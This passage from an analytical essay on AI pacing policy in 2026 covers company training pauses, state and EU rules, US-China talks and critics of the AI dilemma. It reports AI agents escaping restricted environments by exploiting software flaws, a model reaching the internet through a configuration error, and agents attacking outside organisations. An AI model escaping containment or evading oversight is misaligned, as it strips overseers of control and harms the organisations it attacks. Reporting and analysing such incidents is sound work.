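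He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so he agrees with Bostrom that researchers can learn more from a late delay than from an early one. He expects that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In January he had in mind only a slight slowdown. But he still doesn't want companies to stop training new models.

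Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei still wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so he is asking China to cooperate while trying to hold back its AI development.

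Some readers suspected his motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that an earlier warning from Anthropic, in June, came days after the company reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A company near the front would benefit from a slowdown that kept the leading companies in their current order, but it would also profit from racing ahead, so its interests don't show whether the warning is right.

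### A weaker promise and a letter from employees

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed the unconditional promise. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This makes a company's decision to pause depend on its position in the race. If several companies are close together and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models are. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company that isn't clearly ahead would achieve little. That is a good argument for an agreement among companies, but until there is one, the new policy gives the public less to rely on.

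In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want companies to have the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. The letter therefore resembles Buterin's proposal for a pause button more than a call for a ban.

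### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the behavior that earns high scores is strengthened. The last pause affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data.

| Company and date | What it paused | Length |
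|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

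OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, along with many other projects involving Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments from the internet and extend its monitoring. The new monitors use about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitor, a significant amount for a company short of chips.

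Even so, OpenAI's leaders did not seem to want to slow down for long. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development outside the company.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but announced this only on 23 October, in a statement reported by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes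 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, people outside the company could believe that the pause was still in force.

These repairs were worth making and could be done in 11 days. They make it harder for an agent to escape, but they do not resolve the question of why it tries, which is an alignment question that is harder to answer and would take longer. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so the problem extends well beyond Hugging Face.

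The timing models can be used to estimate roughly what pauses of this length achieve. If the launch risk is 50 per cent and safety research lowers it at Bostrom's moderate rate of 10 per cent a year, six weeks of research would reduce the risk to about 49.4 per cent. At Gan's much faster rate, it would fall to about 44 per cent. A pause of a few weeks can give developers time to fix a known fault, but it greatly reduces the overall danger only if safety research is very productive.

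*Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that both companies kept releasing frontier models after promising to pace themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed training their successor.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, the pacing principle would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

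The speed limit, the most original part, would require a company that had finished training a powerful new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a more advanced one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work.

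Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. Anthropic's version would therefore be a weak limit if progress became extremely fast, which is the case it is meant for. It might still give people time to notice that a new model was behaving badly.

The delay to Anthropic's next model followed no particular incident, and the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

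Anthropic has also begun to keep its promise about evaluators. Six researchers from METR have worked inside the company since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators as much access as employees have, because both companies want to protect their intellectual property. With limited access, evaluators may miss the most important project.

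Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says he wants to stop authoritarian states from building AI first, expects AI to bring great benefits, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong.

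Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If so, inspections could partly meet his objection, but if not, no treaty with China would change his mind.

Other critics opposed the proposal for opposite reasons. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has proposed one with Senator Bernie Sanders. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had thought about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. His objections are a small-scale version of the worry that control could turn into oppression. The independent audits and limits on political interference that Amodei proposed in June would reduce that danger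 but not remove it.

### Companies that disagreed

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed in September that the industry should pace frontier development, and he promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That could reduce misuse but would do little about loss of control inside a company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

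Meta opposed a general slowdown more openly. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. In effect, he argued that each company can judge for itself when to wait. This works only if companies judge well and can afford to lose customers while they wait, and a careless company can put everyone else at risk.

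Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounds more worried than Mark Zuckerberg. In an essay of 22 November, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang writes that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He thinks AI researchers will have to leave their "default path" to avoid handing society over to AI. The VOA article quotes no commitment by Meta to slow down.

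Google's conduct shows that one company's delay does little to restrain the others. Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported both regulation and Amodei's plan.

### Four governments

Governments weigh the dangers differently, and what they say does not always match the duties they impose. The table summarises their positions in late 2026.

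| Government | Danger it stresses | Danger it plays down | Binding duties on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Losing the race to China | Loss of control | State laws on safety plans and incident reports, but no general federal law |
| European Union | Harm to safety and rights, and economic decline | Accidents with models that never go on sale | The AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Slow growth and threats to national security | The weakness of voluntary testing | None specific to the most capable models |
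| China | Political disorder and dependence on foreign technology | Abuse of AI by the state | Security reviews and registration for many public services |

### The United States

Vice-President J. D. Vance set out the Trump administration's position at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, listed more than 90 measures, mostly to remove rules, build data centres and export American AI. Both the speech and the plan focused on the danger of falling behind more than on any other.

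The plan addressed some catastrophic risks. It called for testing leading models for national security risks, and for requiring institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The administration therefore proposed some requirements to prevent misuse, but left loss of control mainly to researchers.

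In 2026, the US government intervened more than its language suggested. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington acted twice within about five weeks that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models. In the same period, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published proposals for regulation. But when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a general slowdown in September, Donald Trump refused, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

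On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. The administration uses "SI" for what others call AI, so despite its name, the accord is not mainly about systems that far exceed human ability.

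An outside auditor could still help by reporting when a company ignores its own rules. Customers and investors could then react, and lawmakers would have evidence for a stronger law. But promises matter most when they become expensive to keep, and a company can leave a voluntary accord at that point.

The binding American rules come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. The lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws call the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

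These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and they let companies write their own safety plans. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a leading AI company could easily pay. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from the policy it actually uses. Companies may therefore do more than the law requires or only the minimum, depending on how serious they are about safety.

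A federal AI law is now more likely because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house. The Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Some want tests and audits, while Casar and Representative Yassamin Ansari want to ban superintelligence.

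There is also a dispute about whether a federal law should replace the state laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. He also opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they complied with the federal law.

### The European Union

A European Parliament explainer, first published online in 2020, warns against both underusing and overusing AI. It calls underuse a major threat because Europe could lose its competitive advantage and stagnate. Its examples of overuse are investing in applications that prove useless and using AI for tasks it doesn't suit, such as explaining complex social problems. None of these harms is catastrophic, so the explainer supports only the weak reading of the dilemma.

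The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

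The Act therefore has far more force than California's law, but it applies to what companies sell in Europe. It largely exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and it does not cover military AI. If an unreleased model in an American laboratory repeated the Hugging Face attack, the incident could fall mostly outside the Act. The Act's threshold is a thousand times the computing that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow without approval. The Act is meant to make powerful AI safer to use while companies continue to build it.

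### The United Kingdom and China

Britain was early to take catastrophic risk seriously. It held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up a government institute to test leading models. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Since taking office it has put more weight on economic growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aimed to expand public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. A month later Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

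The institute can find dangers that companies have missed, because its staff are experts and don't depend on sales. But companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order them to hold back a model. Parliament has not passed the promised law, so Britain has no special power to act when the institute finds that a model is dangerous.

Since 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI to the public to follow content rules, which include upholding "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A government that can keep an AI product off the market for political reasons could presumably do so for safety reasons too. But it can also use this power to oppress people when there is no risk of catastrophe to justify it.

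The Chinese government also wants rapid adoption. A plan from August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A Chinese safety framework published the next month lists loss of control among the dangers of AI, but it is non-binding guidance. Chinese media have been hostile to American calls for restraint. The Global Times, in a passage quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The claim about holding back China is partly true, since Amodei does want tighter chip controls.

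### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing welcomed it as an "important pathway" for developing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

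It is less clear how much has happened since. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue existed and that the two sides were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the talks in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet again. After they met, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks, and it describes no formal session of the dialogue.

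The agreement would be broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an unwritten promise is easy to reinterpret. For example, a government could claim that humans were still in control even if its commanders approved a machine's recommendations in two seconds.

A warning channel between governments is a modest but useful step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because a misunderstanding could have started a nuclear war. The hotline did not limit how many missiles either side built. A similar channel for AI could keep one government from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack, while both continue to develop more capable AI.

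Trump, who has called AI almost completely good, said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Bessent's stated aims include sharing methods for testing models before release but do not include inspections.

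## Whether the dilemma is well posed

Companies and governments disagree about how fast to build powerful AI and who should check it. Some critics reject the dilemma itself. They argue that every technology carries risks whether or not it is built, that AI will change the world as slowly as earlier technologies did, that talk of inevitability serves the people who build AI, or that no one could choose for everyone.

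### Risks on every side

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulators to restrict anything that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. When a regulator demands years of extra tests to protect patients from unsafe drugs, other patients die before effective drugs are approved.

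On the weak reading, the dilemma is the same observation applied to AI. That observation may apply too widely, since nuclear power and new medicines also carry risks both ways and officials still manage to choose. In 2001, for example, the US government had to decide how much arsenic to allow in drinking water, which was a hard decision but one that few people would call a dilemma for humanity. By Sunstein's figures, a stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five lives a year to more than a hundred, or about $2 million to $40 million per life saved.

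Powerful AI differs from an arsenic limit in how bad the worst outcome could be and in whether people could correct a mistake. If officials set the limit too high, some people die, but later officials can lower it. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to change the policy. A decision not to build is easier to reverse, because a government that holds back this year can build next year, though this doesn't help people who die in the meantime. This difference favours caution, and it also counts against the strong reading, since abstaining for a few years does not commit anyone to permanent stagnation.

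Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems clear only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to assume nature is benign. Someone thinking this way would count the people AI might kill but not those whom disease will kill without it. Sunstein also notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is slightly smaller. This preference explains why people buy insurance, but it doesn't help them choose between two options that could each end in disaster.

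In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Noah Sachs replies that the principle shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. The Statement on Superintelligence shifts the burden in the same way. Such a rule is reasonable when companies can meet the burden. If none ever could, its supporters would also have to defend a permanent ban despite its downsides.

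Sunstein accepts a weaker principle, under which the response should match the strength of the evidence. Slight evidence of harm might justify only research, while stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence direct controls. California's AI law, which mostly requires disclosure, falls in the middle of this range. The principle is hard to apply to superintelligence because the most convincing evidence of a catastrophe might arrive too late to act on.

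### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can manage AI much as they managed electricity and the internet. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people to keep control of advanced AI without needing a scientific breakthrough.

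Their main argument is that a better AI model changes little by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, all of which takes time. Electric generators brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help to warn the doctor. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

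Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could be dangerous but call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help to determine it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas researchers may have to build more dangerous AI systems to learn how dangerous they are.

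They also describe a dilemma of their own. Policies that would help contain a superintelligence can make ordinary misuse and abuse of power worse, and policies that would reduce those harms can make a superintelligence harder to contain.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Research on risks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
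| Open models and many competing developers | Spreads power and helps defenders | May make a dangerous system impossible to contain |
| Licences and limits on who may build advanced AI | Concentrates power and creates a single point of failure | May keep it in a few hands that governments can watch |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend starting with the policies in the first row and cautiously pursuing those in the second, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. They reject the third approach, which they call nonproliferation, in favour of resilience. This means preparing society to absorb shocks, for example by securing hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

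Their update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but not of safety. They acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The danger depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws, and that these tools mainly helped defenders even though anyone could download them.

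The update also warns that controls tend to grow. The best models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open models too, and perhaps what researchers may publish. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any information about bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. This shows that lawmakers can go too far and then correct themselves.

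Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a middle position. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that limits on access stop working within a couple of years, as AI gets cheaper to run. But she complains that many opponents of nonproliferation stop there, as if the danger no longer existed. She wants people to build defences before the limits stop working. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this leaves only months, and they admit that American governments have done little with the time so far.

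### How the normal view has held up

The economy of 2026 fits their prediction fairly well. Thompson observed in the spring that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that AI seemed likely to automate. These figures can hide losses among particular groups, such as young workers. Mint's November opinion article *Data-centre slowdown* says mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and its author still can't get a bank's chatbot to sort out a transfer. Yet the same article reports that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts claiming to solve 377 open questions in mathematics.

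Narayanan and Kapoor would say that they predicted this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that impacts will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. But if no advance in capability can count against their view, its supporters have to find other ways to test it.

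The Hugging Face incident provides a test, with mixed results. The guide says AI's risks come from its deployment, not its development. But the agents in that attack were still inside OpenAI, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it. On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a robot that stole paperclips because it took an order too literally would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI did pause some work and repair its systems, though the later escape in September suggests that the first repairs were not enough.

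Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology". No earlier machine could design a better version of itself, and he compares an AI that could to a 3D printer that prints its own improved parts. In his Oxford lecture, Clark also says that when he went on paternity leave in November 2025, his colleagues still did much of their own coding. By late February, some of them wrote no code and spent their time directing AI systems and checking the results. He says Anthropic now feels like a company of 40,000 people instead of 4,000.

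This is evidence that adoption can be fast, but Anthropic is not a typical company. Its staff build the technology, most of their work is software, and they can reorganize it without a regulator's approval. Clark's dated predictions will be a better test. He expects people working with AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by April 2027, and AI systems to design their own successors by December 2028. The first prediction could come true while most offices still work much as they do now. The second would be a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

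Researchers disagree about how close that is. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that METR examined a speed-up in Anthropic's progress in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of it. METR relied on data that outsiders can't see. The article also summarises the opposing case of the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further advance takes more resources than the last.

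Commenting on a chart of Anthropic's automated research, Narayanan points out that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and deliver software only moderately faster. He expects AI research to go the same way, with people doing the parts that nobody can specify as a task. But he accepts that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement, could end human control, and he calls it a better target for regulation than computing power. His position is close to that of Amodei, who wants a waiting period before a new model helps build the next, though the two disagree about how likely a closed loop is.

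### Who gains from calling AI inevitable

If powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, people have no choice to make and so face no dilemma. A company that calls AI inevitable therefore avoids having to justify building it, and only has to show that it will build it more safely than somebody else would.

Clark's lecture has a version of this problem. He offers a choice between exploring the future and "retreating from the present", which he defines as ignoring or dismissing what AI can do. Someone who wants to stop AI because they take it seriously does neither. Clark says that slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it, but he then treats the lack of coordination as fixed, even though his company is one of the few whose decisions could change it.

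The TESCREAL Bundle, a 2024 paper in First Monday by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the fullest critique of the ideas behind the race. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock, and argue that these movements inspired and helped to fund the pursuit of AGI. On their account, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both believe that AGI will decide humanity's fate. In their view, that belief makes the race look necessary and draws attention away from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and discrimination against marginalised groups.

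Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally specify what a system is for and test whether it does that safely. Nobody can write such a specification for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. They recommend building AI for defined purposes instead, much as other writers recommend limited AI.

Gebru and Torres's history gives readers a reason to ask where the belief that AGI is necessary comes from, particularly when someone claims that humanity will stagnate or die without it. The history doesn't show that anyone's argument is wrong, since a belief with ugly origins can be true, and many people who worry about AI have never heard of extropianism. Their engineering argument is stronger, but it is an argument against building AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Gebru and Torres would count among the believers,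 could accept most of it.

Other critics accuse the companies of acting purely out of commercial interest, as some readers did when Amodei called for a slowdown. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that self-regulation could turn into a cartel. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published on the Indian news site *Newslaundry*, accepts that the calls to slow down may be self-serving but warns that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

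A speaker's interests should affect how much weight his word carries. Suppose a chief executive would warn of disaster 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings make his product sound powerful. A listener who thought the danger 10 per cent likely should raise her estimate only to about 13 per cent after hearing his warning. If the warning came instead from an independent expert who would give it 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but only 10 per cent of the time if it weren't, she should raise her estimate to about 47 per cent. Neither calculation applies to an argument or experiment that the listener can check for herself.

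Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit when people call the risks speculative, and critics can build careers on scepticism. Others speak against their apparent interest. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, whose job at Meta is to compete in the race, has urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. If it is not inevitable, companies have to defend their decision to build it.

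### Who could choose

The dilemma is usually put as a question about what "we" should do, although Suleyman admits that no functioning "we" exists yet. Mitcham and Fuchs show that in The Coming Wave the word refers at different points to the two authors, AI researchers and entrepreneurs, scientists and engineers in general, the West, or all of humanity. These groups have very different powers, so "we must slow down" can sound like a plan if "we" means researchers but like a wish if it means humanity.

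Suleyman thinks the best hope for containment is a stronger nation-state. In a 2025 review of his book for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood reply that no state can contain these technologies alone, since almost anyone could eventually use what China or the United States invents. They think containment has to be international and would require states to give up some sovereignty, whether to a world government or through a much milder arrangement. They also think competition between states is avoidable, because countries could choose détente.

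They are right about the limits of a single state, but their answer has the same gap as Suleyman's. They write that "we could choose detente", but no government can choose it alone. International bodies also depend on states to pay for inspectors and punish cheats. Weak states would make containment harder at every level, so Suleyman's advice to strengthen them is still sound as a first step. Worley doubts even the steps that states could take, calling most of Suleyman's proposals "largely unattainable" because of their cost and bureaucracy.

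If nobody chooses for humanity as a whole, then open development, strict control and abstention are possible futures, not options that anyone can pick. The actual choices are smaller, such as whether a company delays a model, a legislature requires audits, or a government allows inspections. Each of these actors needs to know how its own decision would change the risk, and an estimate for humanity as a whole doesn't show this. A small country with no AI industry, for example, might have little effect on the race by banning superintelligence at home but a considerable effect by voting for a treaty.

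Suleyman could answer that people can create a "we" for a particular purpose, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every country has since joined that agreement. An agreement on AI would be much harder, because substitutes for those chemicals were available and no country expected to dominate the world by continuing to use the originals, but the example shows that a "we" can be formed where none existed.

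### Which reading survives

None of these objections refutes the weak reading. Sunstein's argument supports it, but also shows that it can't guide a decision until someone compares the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also see serious risks both in restricting AI and in leaving its uses unregulated.

The strong reading, that every option is likely to end badly, fails if AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because open development would then probably be survivable. Suppose open development has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if they are right and a 90 per cent chance if they are wrong. Anyone who thinks they are more than about 47 per cent likely to be right should then put the overall chance of catastrophe below one half. On these figures, a less confident reader needs another reason to reject the strong reading. One such reason is that there is only weak evidence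 that abstaining from superintelligence would lead to collapse.

Arguments against the claim that powerful AI is inevitable do not make any branch less dangerous, but they remove a common excuse for dismissing the option of not building it. The lack of a "we" that could make the choice is a problem for anyone who offers the dilemma as advice. It is less of a problem for the strong reading as a forecast, because a world in which nobody can choose might still end badly, and is perhaps more likely to.
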